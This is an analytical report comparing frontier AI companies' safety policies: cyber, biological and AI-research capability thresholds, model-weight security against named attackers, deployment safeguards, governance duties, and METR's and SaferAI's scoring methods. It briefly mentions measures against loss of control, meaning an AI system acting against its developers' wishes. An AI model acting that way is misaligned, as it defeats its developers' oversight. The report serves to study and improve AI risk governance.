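OpenAI's High level applies to a model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind's threshold applies to a model that gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without meeting Google DeepMind's threshold.

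Suppose a model finds vulnerabilities automatically, but criminals can already buy similar ones cheaply and defenders patch them quickly. The model has the ability OpenAI describes, but the extra harm might be modest. Restricting access would not keep the model below Google DeepMind's threshold, because the company considers the risk a model would pose "absent mitigation measures".

Anterola and colleagues nevertheless judge that the two thresholds describe roughly the same danger and could share a minimum standard. They found no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level at the other two companies. Soon afterwards, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had designated as Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding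 each step.

OpenAI's newer documents bring its approach somewhat closer to Google DeepMind's. The second and third cyber tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework repeat most of the High and Critical wording, but the second tier adds that the model's help must go to "small organizations". OpenAI also defines the risks the framework covers partly by their consequences, with figures for deaths and losses close to those in SB 53, although the tiers themselves still mainly describe what a model can do.

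Anterola and colleagues use two models from April 2026 to show the practical effect of Anthropic's missing cyber threshold. Testers gave each model ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack twice, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it six times. OpenAI classified its model as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview triggered nothing under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, although Anthropic could still choose to take precautions.

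### Putting a price on a threshold

To compare the two kinds of threshold, Anterola and colleagues use a formula from risk analysis:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They apply it to ten kinds of cyberattack, first without AI and then with a model as capable as Mythos Preview available to the public. Their figures for ransomware attacks on large companies show how it works:

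1. Without AI, attackers make 50,000 attempts a year, half succeed, and each success costs $4 million. The expected harm is $100 billion.
2. AI adds 10% more attempts, or 5,000.
3. Of these, 60% succeed, a rate taken from the model's six completions in ten attempts at the simulation.
4. The additional harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

Across all ten kinds of attack, the additional harm comes to $67.9 billion a year. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring that harm below $1 billion. The $1 billion benchmark comes from California's SB 53, but the statute applies it to a single incident, whereas the calculation adds up many small ones over a year.

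Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that little evidence supports these figures. They describe their parameters as "author-calibrated priors for illustration", meaning their own starting estimates. They chose the ten baseline amounts to make the total match an outside estimate of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, which has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also estimate the success rate in step 3 a second way, from the separate stages of an attack, and get 8.4%, about a seventh of the rate they used.

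Nearly three quarters of the $67.9 billion in expected harm comes from phishing, simple malware and other common attacks. By the same calculation, a model that never completed the simulated network attack would still add about $49.9 billion. If that were right, a model could cause that much harm without coming near the abilities in OpenAI's High level. Google DeepMind's threshold might not apply either, since it concerns "high impact" attacks. But the calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders, which is probably most useful against common attacks.

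The minimum standard that Anterola and colleagues propose for cyberattacks does not depend on the dollar amounts. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the full simulation, within a fixed limit on computing effort, at a rate distinguishable from zero. To avoid reacting to one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success in any number of attempts meets this requirement, so the precaution has no effect. Requiring a minimum number of successes would work better.

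### Why biology has no number

The same formula produces no usable figure for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues find that the three companies' lower thresholds already have broadly similar wording, but the evidence needed to measure them is missing. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero. Nobody has observed the success rate for a complete attack, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but they have no past attacks to check their estimates against.

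Tests of AI models cover only part of what an attack requires. An attacker has to plan, acquire materials, possibly enhance the agent, prepare it for use, spread it and avoid detection. AI helps most with the stages that depend on information, while several others require physical materials or practical laboratory skill. Because every necessary stage has to succeed, the probability of a successful attack is the product of the probabilities for each stage.

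Suppose AI raises the chance of a good plan from 50% to 100%, and the remaining stages together succeed once in 10,000 attempts. The chance of a successful attack doubles, from one in 20,000 to one in 10,000, but remains very low. So a high score on a test of biological knowledge doesn't show how close a model is to making an attack likely. Anterola and colleagues caution against taking too much comfort from this. Attackers may have several ways to acquire or spread an agent, and AI design tools and automated laboratories are beginning to lower the practical barriers.

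They found no single test that covers a complete attack, still leaves room for models to improve, and has been independently validated. Anthropic's trials of how much a model helps people with biological protocols come closest to covering the whole process, but outsiders can't repeat them. This means nine companies have set thresholds for the risk that is hardest to measure, and they agree mostly on which danger to watch for.

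### Where the numbers can be compared

For AI research, the companies have at least published figures that can be compared. OpenAI's Critical level includes a large improvement between model generations in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for "several months". Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold of double the normal rate of progress. Google DeepMind once gave a twofold increase as an example but has since dropped it.

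Anterola and colleagues show that the first two can be equivalent. A year at double speed produces 12 extra months of progress. Three months at five times the normal speed produces 15 months of progress, which is also 12 extra. This assumes that "several months" means three and that both companies use the same normal rate.

They propose the fivefold rate for three months as a minimum for all three companies. Google DeepMind's wording is compatible with this minimum mainly because the wording includes no number. On a combined index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times its earlier rate, which is below the proposed minimum but above Anthropic's own multiple. However, the measurement covers only about four months and does not show that AI caused the increase.

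Anthropic has since made its threshold harder to reach. Version 3.4 requires progress at twice the expected rate and twice the fastest rate seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better methods together bring a ninefold improvement in a normal year. Doubling the rate would bring two ninefold improvements in one year, for an 81-fold improvement overall.

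### The case for different wording

Companies have reasons not to use identical thresholds. Microsoft defends its descriptive levels by arguing that they "offer important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the science of risk assessment is young. Magic builds coding models, so it makes sense that it describes cyberattacks in more detail than biological weapons, which it lists only as a potential concern. The same ability can also call for different protections depending on how a company releases the model. Anterola and colleagues assume that publishing a model's weights doubles the additional harm compared with ordinary public access, while limiting access to vetted users removes more than 99% of it. These figures are guesses, but it is plausible that wider access increases harm.

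This defence explains some differences better than others. A company's products may affect which risks it needs to track and what protections it needs, but they do not explain why a science graduate is "basic" in one policy and "medium-skilled" in another, or why only some companies give their baseline a date. Companies could standardise those details and still choose their own thresholds. The minimum standards that Anterola and colleagues propose would also let any company be stricter.

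Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed a threshold, and instead asks developers to make a strong argument for safety. It concedes that this flexibility has a drawback, because one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and it would prefer outside bodies to judge the arguments.

Flexible thresholds are also easier to revise when models approach or meet them. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons after conceding that many models already met the literal wording. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Both companies may have learned something about the risks that justified a change, but a threshold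 restrains a developer only if it is still in place when a model crosses it.

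## How far do security, deployment mitigations and governance match?

METR's table shows almost complete agreement on the protections a company must apply when a model crosses a capability threshold. Eleven of the twelve policies include model weight security, and all twelve include deployment mitigations and governance (which METR calls "accountability"). The policy passages behind these 35 marks range from a single sentence to a list of seven criteria.

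### Which attackers must the security stop?

A promise to protect model weights is hard to judge unless the company names the attackers it has in mind, because security that keeps out a lone hacker may not keep out a foreign intelligence agency. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic and Microsoft refer to a scale from the research organisation RAND, which has five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the one below. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined these levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), after identifying 38 ways to steal weights and estimating which attackers could carry out each one.

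| RAND level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state agencies carrying out standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies, when the theft is a top priority for them |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn security level 5 into detailed requirements. It describes attackers at that level as having expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art".

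The next table places the eleven policies on this scale, using the passages METR quoted in December 2025. Google DeepMind chose its own levels. The other levels are estimates based on the companies' wording.

| Company | What the company provides for | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong protection against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and some state programmes | About 3 |
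| Microsoft | Protection of high-risk models against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" | 3 |
| xAI | Protection against a "motivated non-state actor" | 2 or 3 |
| Magic | Very strong protection against non-state attackers and "eventually" against states | 3, later 4 or 5 |
| G42 | Security that makes theft "highly unlikely", even by state-sponsored groups | About 4, taken literally |
| Google DeepMind | Recommended levels that rise with the model's abilities | 2 to 4 |
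| OpenAI | Six kinds of security practice, such as access management | Unclear |
| Amazon | Specific controls, such as encryption and hardware security tokens | Unclear |
| Cohere | General corporate controls, with tighter limits on access to unreleased weights | Unclear |
| Meta | Access for a small group, and protection against hacking | Unclear |
| NVIDIA | Access "initially" limited to essential staff, with "rigorous security protocols" | Unclear |

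Six companies describe the attackers they aim to stop clearly enough to be placed on the scale. The other five may still have good security. Amazon describes its controls in more detail than most, including the encryption standard, and a security expert could probably estimate which attackers they would stop. Cohere says that its access controls protect against "insider and external threats", but this covers almost anyone and does not specify how capable an attacker the controls should stop.

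Comparing level numbers directly can mislead. G42 has its own scale of four levels, and its level 2 covers state-sponsored attackers, whom RAND's level 2 would not reliably stop. G42's levels 3 and 4 are hard to tell apart, since both require security that can resist "concerted attempts" with support from state programmes. G42 had not yet tied either level to a threshold, but said it would do so after a model crossed one of its initial thresholds.

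Meta's wording has a different problem, which is that it allows for cost only when theft would do the most harm. For models at its High level of risk, Meta promises protections "to prevent hacking or exfiltration". For models at Critical, the more dangerous level, it limits access to fewer people but promises the protections only as far as they are "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta would also stop developing a Critical model, but it would still have to protect the weights.

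OpenAI has not specified what security a model at the Critical level needs. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, the company said it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Astra has since reached that level for cybersecurity. A coder should also read OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, which has a separate chapter on managing security risks.

### Security in the 2026 versions

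Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) still includes the sentence on cybercrime groups and insiders, so its place on the scale is unchanged. Google DeepMind has moved up from level 2 to "2+" for three kinds of risk.

xAI's revision is harder to interpret. In August 2025 the company stated that its security was "sufficient" to prevent theft by a motivated non-state actor. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, replaces this with a promise to maintain a "Security Goal". This is a document identifying the attackers that xAI's protections are designed to stop, including insiders and state-sponsored actors. xAI now names more capable attackers, but its security section no longer contains the claim that its protections are sufficient against any of them. It does name more of the protections themselves, such as encrypting the weights and monitoring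 for unauthorised transfers. A coder who recorded only the strongest attacker named would report a large improvement.

Anthropic's current policy could also mislead a coder who searches for key terms. Version 3.4 mentions security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for two of its thresholds, but only in its recommendations for the whole industry. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's own plan is to maintain or improve the protections described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which it published when it released Claude Opus 4. For automated AI research, it promises to complete ambitious research projects on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers, but does not promise that the defences will work.

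Google DeepMind took a similar position in the policy METR coded. It recommended level 4 for a model that could automate AI research, but said the whole industry had to adopt it. Both companies have a reasonable argument, because strong security at one developer helps less if a state can steal an equally capable model from another. But both statements are weaker than a company's promise that it will reach level 4.

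Naver, the one company without METR's mark for weight security, has since replaced its policy, so that result needs a fresh check.

A finer code would record the strongest attacker that a company plans to stop, as none named, non-state, or state. A second code would record whether the company promises this protection or only recommends it. Of the eleven companies with METR's mark, five promise protection against a named attacker and one, Google DeepMind, recommends it. Applying both codes to the twelve policies would take 24 decisions. At least three would be open to dispute: whether Cohere's mention of insiders counts, whether Magic's "eventually" amounts to a promise about state attackers, and whether xAI's Security Goal promises protection or only a document.

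These codes would still miss some useful protections. Magic also promises to protect its code, and xAI tries to stop others from collecting its models' reasoning in bulk to copy their abilities. Such secrets can be harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that someone can pass on a valuable research idea in a brief conversation.

### What must the safeguards achieve?

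Deployment mitigations generally work only while the model's weights are secure, as Magic notes in its policy. Naver's policy, as METR coded it, had deployment mitigations but no weight security, so its safeguards depended on security that the policy did not address.

All twelve companies describe some kind of safeguard, but only some say how well it has to work. The table groups the companies by the strongest requirement in the passages METR quotes, including passages from other chapters of its report.

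| What the company specifies | Companies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What attackers must be unable to do | Anthropic, G42, Amazon | A "determined actor" should not be able to reliably obtain weapons advice (G42) |
| An acceptable level of risk, effectiveness or test performance | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Naver, xAI | Mitigations must keep the model's risk at "medium" (Microsoft) |
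| Safeguards, with no required result | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA | Blocklists, classifiers and human review (Cohere) |

Anthropic's version 2.2 had the most detailed standard. To release a model that needed stronger protections, the company had to show that its safeguards were robust to "persistent attempts" at misuse. The seven criteria covered threat modelling, layered defences, attack testing, quick repairs, monitoring, access for trusted users, and models running on a partner's systems. For attack testing, the company had to show that people with realistic resources were highly unlikely to consistently obtain information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe.

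Google DeepMind uses a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a model's risk is acceptable. The evidence can include automated tests and attempts by testers to defeat the safeguards. The company releases the model externally only after an internal body accepts the argument, but that body decides what "acceptable" means. OpenAI is more specific about the process. It chooses a way to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and sets a minimum level.

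Amazon is easy to misclassify because METR quotes the relevant passages in separate chapters. The chapter on halting deployment quotes Amazon's promise to test whether its safeguards adequately reduce the risk, for example by preventing malicious actors from reliably drawing out a dangerous ability. The chapter on deployment mitigations quotes a list of Amazon's current practices, including filtering training data, blocking harmful requests and responding to incidents. A coder who read only that list would group Amazon with Cohere.

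NVIDIA's mark is based on one measure. The company says it will restrict customers from freely fine-tuning its frontier models without safeguards in NeMo Customizer, its tool for adapting models. Fine-tuning is additional training, which can teach a model dangerous skills or make it refuse less often. The restriction addresses this risk, but the quoted passage does not cover a user who asks the original model for dangerous help.

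Lists of safeguards have an advantage over general standards because outsiders can more easily check whether a company uses a particular filter than whether its remaining risk is "acceptable". The best policies would include both. Anthropic's seven criteria come close because they specify kinds of protection and the result those protections must achieve.

A coder also has to decide whether a description of current practice is a promise to continue it. Cohere writes that its filters "detect and intercept" attempts to create unsafe outputs. Zhu's codebook counts such statements as commitments of the strongest kind, equal to "must" and "will", because a policy written in the present tense normally describes standing practice. Another coder could reasonably disagree, especially about a passage headed "current" practices, such as Amazon's. Under a stricter rule, Cohere might lose its mark for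 deployment mitigations.

### Safeguards in the 2026 versions

Meta's standard has become more detailed but also more permissive about releasing dangerous models. Zhu quotes the changelog for the 2026 version, in which the measure for models at the High level of risk changes from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". If testing before safeguards are applied suggests a model has reached the High level, Meta can now release it with strong additional evidence that the safeguards withstand attack well enough to reduce the risk to moderate or lower. A mark for deployment mitigations would not show either change.

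xAI made nearly the opposite trade. The sections of xAI's June 2026 framework on weapons and loss of control no longer contain its numerical limits on restricted answers and lying. Instead, the company promises to proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, after allowing for a margin of safety. This is a firmer promise to hold back a failing model, but outsiders can no longer check the result against a published limit.

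Microsoft now requires the remaining risk to be "low or medium" and provides for retesting the model after adding safeguards. Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers, which filter dangerous requests and answers. It also recommends that every developer make a strong argument that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects to meet that standard itself but "cannot make guarantees". Anthropic can test whether its classifiers meet the promised minimum, but attackers may improve until that minimum is no longer enough.

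The three groups in the table could serve as a finer code. It would need only twelve decisions, but each would require reading the whole policy, as Amazon's case shows. Four of them could cause disagreement:

- Amazon gives its standard only as an example of adequate protection.
- Magic requires safeguards before wide release but leaves most of the details for later.
- Anthropic now separates its own promises from the result it expects to achieve.
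- Meta's new wording refers to attacks but still defines success as a level of risk.

### Who is responsible for carrying out the policy?

Accountability is the broadest of the three elements. METR includes internal oversight, outside scrutiny and publication under this one heading, so a company can earn the mark in many ways. The next table divides it into five narrower questions:

- **Officer:** Does the company name one post that is responsible for the policy or its final decisions?
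- **Board:** Does the company's board of directors have a role?
- **Decision:** Does the company say who approves a model's release or further development?
- **Publication:** Does it promise to publish information about test results?
- **Staff reports:** Can staff report concerns or violations through a defined channel?

The answers come from METR's quotations. "No" means that the quoted passages contain no such provision, though the full policy may. OpenAI, for example, refers readers to an appendix for details of who does what.

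| Company | Officer | Board | Decision | Publication | Staff reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Naver | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| G42 | Doubtful | No | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Magic | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |
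| Google DeepMind | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Doubtful | No | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Doubtful | No | Doubtful |
| Clear "yes" | 3 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 3 |

All twelve companies receive the same mark for accountability, but they give from zero to five clear answers to the questions asked here. Most say who makes the decision, while few name a responsible officer or give staff a way to report violations. Ranking the companies by clear answers also produces a different order from METR's overall results. Cohere has the fewest of METR's nine marks but three clear answers, because it gives its chief scientist the final decision on releases and promises to publish evaluation results. Google DeepMind has all nine marks but only one clear answer.

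The single mark can cover a wide range of governance commitments, as Anthropic's and xAI's policies show. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy lists eight governance duties. These include keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer and commissioning a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures. Staff can report violations anonymously to more than one person, and if a report concerns the officer, one recipient must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all such reports.

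In August 2025, by contrast, xAI said it assigns "risk owners" for particular risks, without saying who they are or who supervises them. It also mentioned legal protections for employees who warn government agencies of imminent threats, and steps it "may" take in an emergency. xAI's 2026 framework keeps the risk owners and adds a promise to send incident reports to the authorities when the law requires it. Its section on accepting risk still doesn't name who makes the decision.

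Anthropic's governance section has become weaker in some respects. In version 2.2, the company promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than its basic protections, and to run exercises for emergencies such as theft of the weights. Neither promise is among the eight duties in version 3.4. A coder who counted duties would miss such losses if the company added other duties in their place.

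### Why governance is hard to code

Even the narrower questions need careful definitions. Three companies clearly meet the table's "Officer" criterion because it accepts a chief executive or chief scientist with many other responsibilities. Microsoft is doubtful because it gives the decision to several executives "or their delegates", and Magic is doubtful because it promises to appoint someone to report to the board but does not name a post. Stelling and colleagues looked for a dedicated risk officer and found a comparable role only at Anthropic.

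The word "board" can mislead too. G42's Frontier AI Governance Board is a committee of four senior staff, including the company's lawyer, and not its board of directors. The board's power also varies among the four companies with a clear "yes". Naver's board or its risk committee makes the final decision on risks that a working group raises. Magic's board receives a quarterly report and approves changes to the company's testing threshold. A coder who wants to know who can stop a release should ask that question directly.

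The element could also be divided into the four tasks in the EU Code of Practice, which METR quotes: overseeing how risk is managed, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. xAI's risk owners clearly cover only the second task. Coding the four tasks separately would show whether anyone checks the people who manage the risks, which the presence of an officer or a decision process does not establish.

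Answering the five questions would take 60 decisions, ten of which are doubtful in the table. The answers would also need frequent updates, since Zhu found 86 material changes to governance commitments, more than in any of the study's eight other categories. Where companies published an account of a revision, the account left 78% of the governance changes unclear on the strict reading. Analysts would therefore have to compare the policy texts rather than rely on changelogs.

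### What the finer codes would cost

The proposed codes would replace METR's 36 decisions on these three elements with 96: 24 on security, 12 on deployment mitigations and 60 on governance. If finding, quoting and coding a passage takes ten minutes, one person would need about 16 hours, and a second independent coder would double the total. At the same pace, the 780 scores in Stelling and colleagues' study would take one person 130 hours, so the finer codes would add a modest amount of work to METR's method.

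Disagreements would add to the cost. The examples above include 17 disputed or doubtful decisions, or 18% of the total, but the real share could be higher. In Zhu's study, repeat runs by a language model did not match the codes for 35% of commitments, although each commitment required several decisions.

An analyst with little time should start by recording the strongest attacker each company plans to stop. This takes twelve decisions and separates policies that METR groups together under its mark for weight security. The question about boards also takes little effort, because it produced no doubtful answers once "board" was defined as the board of directors. The question about officers is a poor choice without a tighter definition, since four of its twelve answers are doubtful.

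## What do other categories and graded scores show?

Other analysts have divided the policies into as few as three categories and as many as 65, and some have also graded them. Their results help show how much METR's findings depend on its nine elements and yes-or-no marks.

### Three other ways to divide the policies

*Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, covers only the policies of the Forum's six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It focuses on which risks the members include and where they set their thresholds. The Forum sees an emerging consensus on three kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as a model pursuing goals that conflict with human intentions. Each member's policy covers at least two of the three.

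The Forum also distinguishes two kinds of threshold. An *enabling capability threshold* is an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the company added no safeguards. An *acceptable development or deployment threshold* is the standard that a model with such an ability must meet, with its safeguards in place, before the company trains it further or releases it. METR's row for capability thresholds covers only the enabling kind, so a company can receive the mark without saying when a dangerous model would be safe enough to release.

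METR's table also does not record which baseline each company compares its models with. According to the Forum, a fixed baseline could hold back a company whose competitors are less careful, while a baseline that moves with the market could lead to "risk creep", a gradual rise in the risk that companies accept.

Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson (2025) group practices into three broad areas in *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. To summarise current thinking on how to write an effective policy, they drew on governments and researchers as well as companies, so their list may include practices that are recommended but not widely adopted. They finished the paper in early February 2025, the same month that Amazon, Cohere, G42 and NVIDIA published their policies.

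*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), by a team led from Oxford, compares the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international risk management standards such as ISO 31000. The team chose these five policies because they are among the most established.

| Comparison | Purpose | Categories | Documents covered | Relation to the companies |
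|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Describe how members choose risks and set thresholds | Three kinds of risk and two kinds of threshold | Six members' policies | The companies are its members |
| Buhl and colleagues | Summarise thinking on how to write an effective policy | Risk identification and assessment; mitigation; governance | Work by companies, governments and researchers | Companies' views are one of three sources |
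| Ziosi and colleagues | Find what policies and standards can learn from each other | Risk management system; criteria; identification; analysis; evaluation; treatment | Five policies and several international standards | No author lists a developer as an affiliation; three work at SaferAI, which helped G42 write its policy |

The comparison with standards adds the most to METR's results. Ziosi and colleagues started from practices in other industries, so they could find components that every policy lacked, which METR could not do because it took its categories from existing policies. For example, under the standards, organisations should give their staff enough resources to manage risk, but most of the five policies are ambiguous about this or don't mention it. The policies also tend not to explain why a company chose a particular threshold, or how a test result translates into the likelihood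 and severity of harm.

The standards are also stricter about updating. METR marks all twelve companies as having this element. But under the standards, an organisation should continually improve how suitable, adequate and effective its risk management is, and a promise to revise the document does not ensure that.

But a policy that departs from the standards is not necessarily worse, because the standards have gaps too. Unlike several AI policies, they rarely provide for outsiders to test a product for dangerous abilities, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years.

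These comparisons are not fully independent. Ben Bucknall worked on both the Oxford-led comparison and the one with Buhl and Masterson. Siméon Campos of SaferAI worked on the Oxford-led comparison and on SaferAI's scores.

### How SaferAI turns a policy into a percentage

Stelling and colleagues also took their categories from outside the AI industry. Their 65 criteria come from a risk management framework that three of them had helped to write, which adapts practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall under four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

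- *Risk identification* covers how a company works out what could go wrong.
- *Risk analysis and evaluation* covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures that risk.
- *Risk treatment* covers its protections and how it checks that they work.
- *Risk governance* covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and what the company discloses.

The scale has seven steps: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. A policy gets 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, and 10% if it barely acknowledges it. It gets 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% only for meeting the highest possible standard. The steps are closer together at the ends because the researchers thought the difference between silence and a brief mention needed more precision.

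OpenAI's score for risk identification shows how the weights work:

1. OpenAI gets 75% for covering known risks and 50% for justifying the ones it leaves out. These count equally, for an average of about 63%.
2. It gets 0% for looking for unknown risks.
3. It gets 18% for risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a danger could lead to harm.
4. The weights for these three parts are 40%, 20% and 40%, so the result is (0.4 × 63) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.4 × 18), or about 32%.

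Discretionary language lowers a score, so a company that says it "may consider" a step scores lower than one that says it "will" take it. On some criteria, the researchers make an exception for companies that let third parties verify their practices, since an audit can provide accountability without a firm public promise.

This penalty captures changes that presence coding misses. When xAI replaced its February 2025 draft in August, it changed "would" to "may" in several places. It had promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances, but now said only that it "may notify" them. Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's scores for handling emergencies, using outside auditors and sharing information. METR, by contrast, gave xAI the mark for accountability only after this revision. Both decisions are defensible because xAI had added risk owners while weakening other promises.

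The penalty works less well on pausing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI share the highest score, 50%. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at its critical thresholds, whereas xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". OpenAI lost points for not covering the withdrawal of a model already in use, but xAI should have lost at least as many for its hedge. Microsoft's promise to pause is much firmer than xAI's, yet Microsoft and seven other companies scored 25% or less. Microsoft may have scored low because the criterion requires a company to link a pause to a defined level of protection, but xAI's wording does not clearly do that either.

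The study also contains two sets of scores for this criterion. Meta and OpenAI have 50% each in one set, but Meta has 75% and OpenAI 25% in the appendix. The judgement of each company therefore differs by 25 percentage points, though the overall results are nearly the same.

### From 34% to 8%

The table compares SaferAI's scores with METR's marks from December 2025. Both groups read the same versions of the policies that changed during 2025, so the differences come mainly from how they coded the text.

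| Company | METR marks (of 9) | SaferAI overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% |
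| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median | 8.5 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best of each | – | 51% | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% |

For the last row, Stelling and colleagues combined the highest scores that any company earned on each criterion, using the usual weights. The resulting hypothetical policy scores 51%, almost three times the median. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company other than the best-known developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Cohere, which ranks last overall, has the best score for prioritizing the most severe and probable risks.

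The gap is widest in governance, where the combined policy scores 75% and the median company 20%, so good practices exist but few companies have adopted them. In risk analysis, even the combined policy scores only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods companies need for this may not exist yet.

The 51% is probably somewhat too high an estimate of what a company could achieve. Picking the highest of twelve scores also selects for lenient scoring. Companies with less capable models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to keep them soon. And a practice that suits one company may not suit another.

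Several of the lowest scores are on subjects for which METR has no row. No company scored above 10% on looking for unidentified kinds of risk. The median score was 6% for measures against loss of control, meaning an AI system acting against its developers' wishes. All twelve companies scored 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

### How closely do the marks and scores agree?

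A *rank correlation* measures how similar two orderings are, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Companies with equal results share an average rank, so the six with all nine METR marks each rank 3.5. The rank correlation between METR's totals and SaferAI's overall scores is 0.89, or 0.91 with the totals in SaferAI's appendix. METR's simple marks therefore rank the companies in roughly the same order as SaferAI's 780 graded scores.

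Most of this agreement comes from the distinction between companies with all nine elements and the rest. If METR had recorded only that distinction, the correlation would still be 0.85. Every company with all nine scores at least 18%, and no other company scores more than 18%. Among the six companies with missing marks, the correlation is lower, at 0.75. For example, Magic has seven marks but scores 11%, while NVIDIA has five and scores 16%.

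METR's marks are least informative for the companies that have all of them. Anthropic's score is nearly double Microsoft's, although their METR profiles are identical. Microsoft and Amazon have the same score despite different profiles. Scores span 16 percentage points among the six companies with no missing marks and ten among the six with missing marks.

Overall agreement also hides differences between elements. The next table matches five of METR's elements with SaferAI's closest criteria.

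| METR element | Companies with the mark | Closest SaferAI criterion | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Thresholds defined in words | 25% or 50% for the nine companies with the mark, 10% for the other three |
| Model weight security | 11 | Security measures | From 0% (xAI and Naver) to 74% (Amazon) |
| Deployment mitigations | 12 | Safeguards against misuse | From 10% to 40% |
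| Capability elicitation | 7 | Reasons to think that tests reveal a model's full abilities | Five companies at 0%; OpenAI highest at 90% |
| Evaluation frequency | 9 | A fixed schedule for tests | Seven companies at 10% or less; Anthropic highest at 100% |

For capability thresholds, METR's marks divide the companies the same way as a cut-off between 10% and 25% on SaferAI's scores. This holds even for xAI, whose thresholds METR and SaferAI describe differently. The marks and scores don't match this way for evaluation frequency. Seven companies have very low scores, but only three lack METR's mark, so at least four of the seven have it. METR accepts a promise to test before deployment as a timeline, while SaferAI looks for regular tests, such as Naver's quarterly evaluations.

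Even a graded score needs a narrow definition, as the security results show. Amazon scores highest for the security measures it describes, with nearly three pages on matters such as encryption. Meta gets 10% for its measures but 75% for stating what its security should achieve at each level of risk. OpenAI gets 40% for its measures and 10% for stating the required result. A single grade for security would have obscured these differences, much as METR's mark does.

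### Testing the scores

The percentages are hard to interpret on their own. The researchers chose the steps on the scale, so a move from 25% to 50% may not represent the same improvement as a move from 50% to 75%. Anthropic's 34% also does not mean that its models are a third as safe as an airliner, or that its policy removes a third of the risk.

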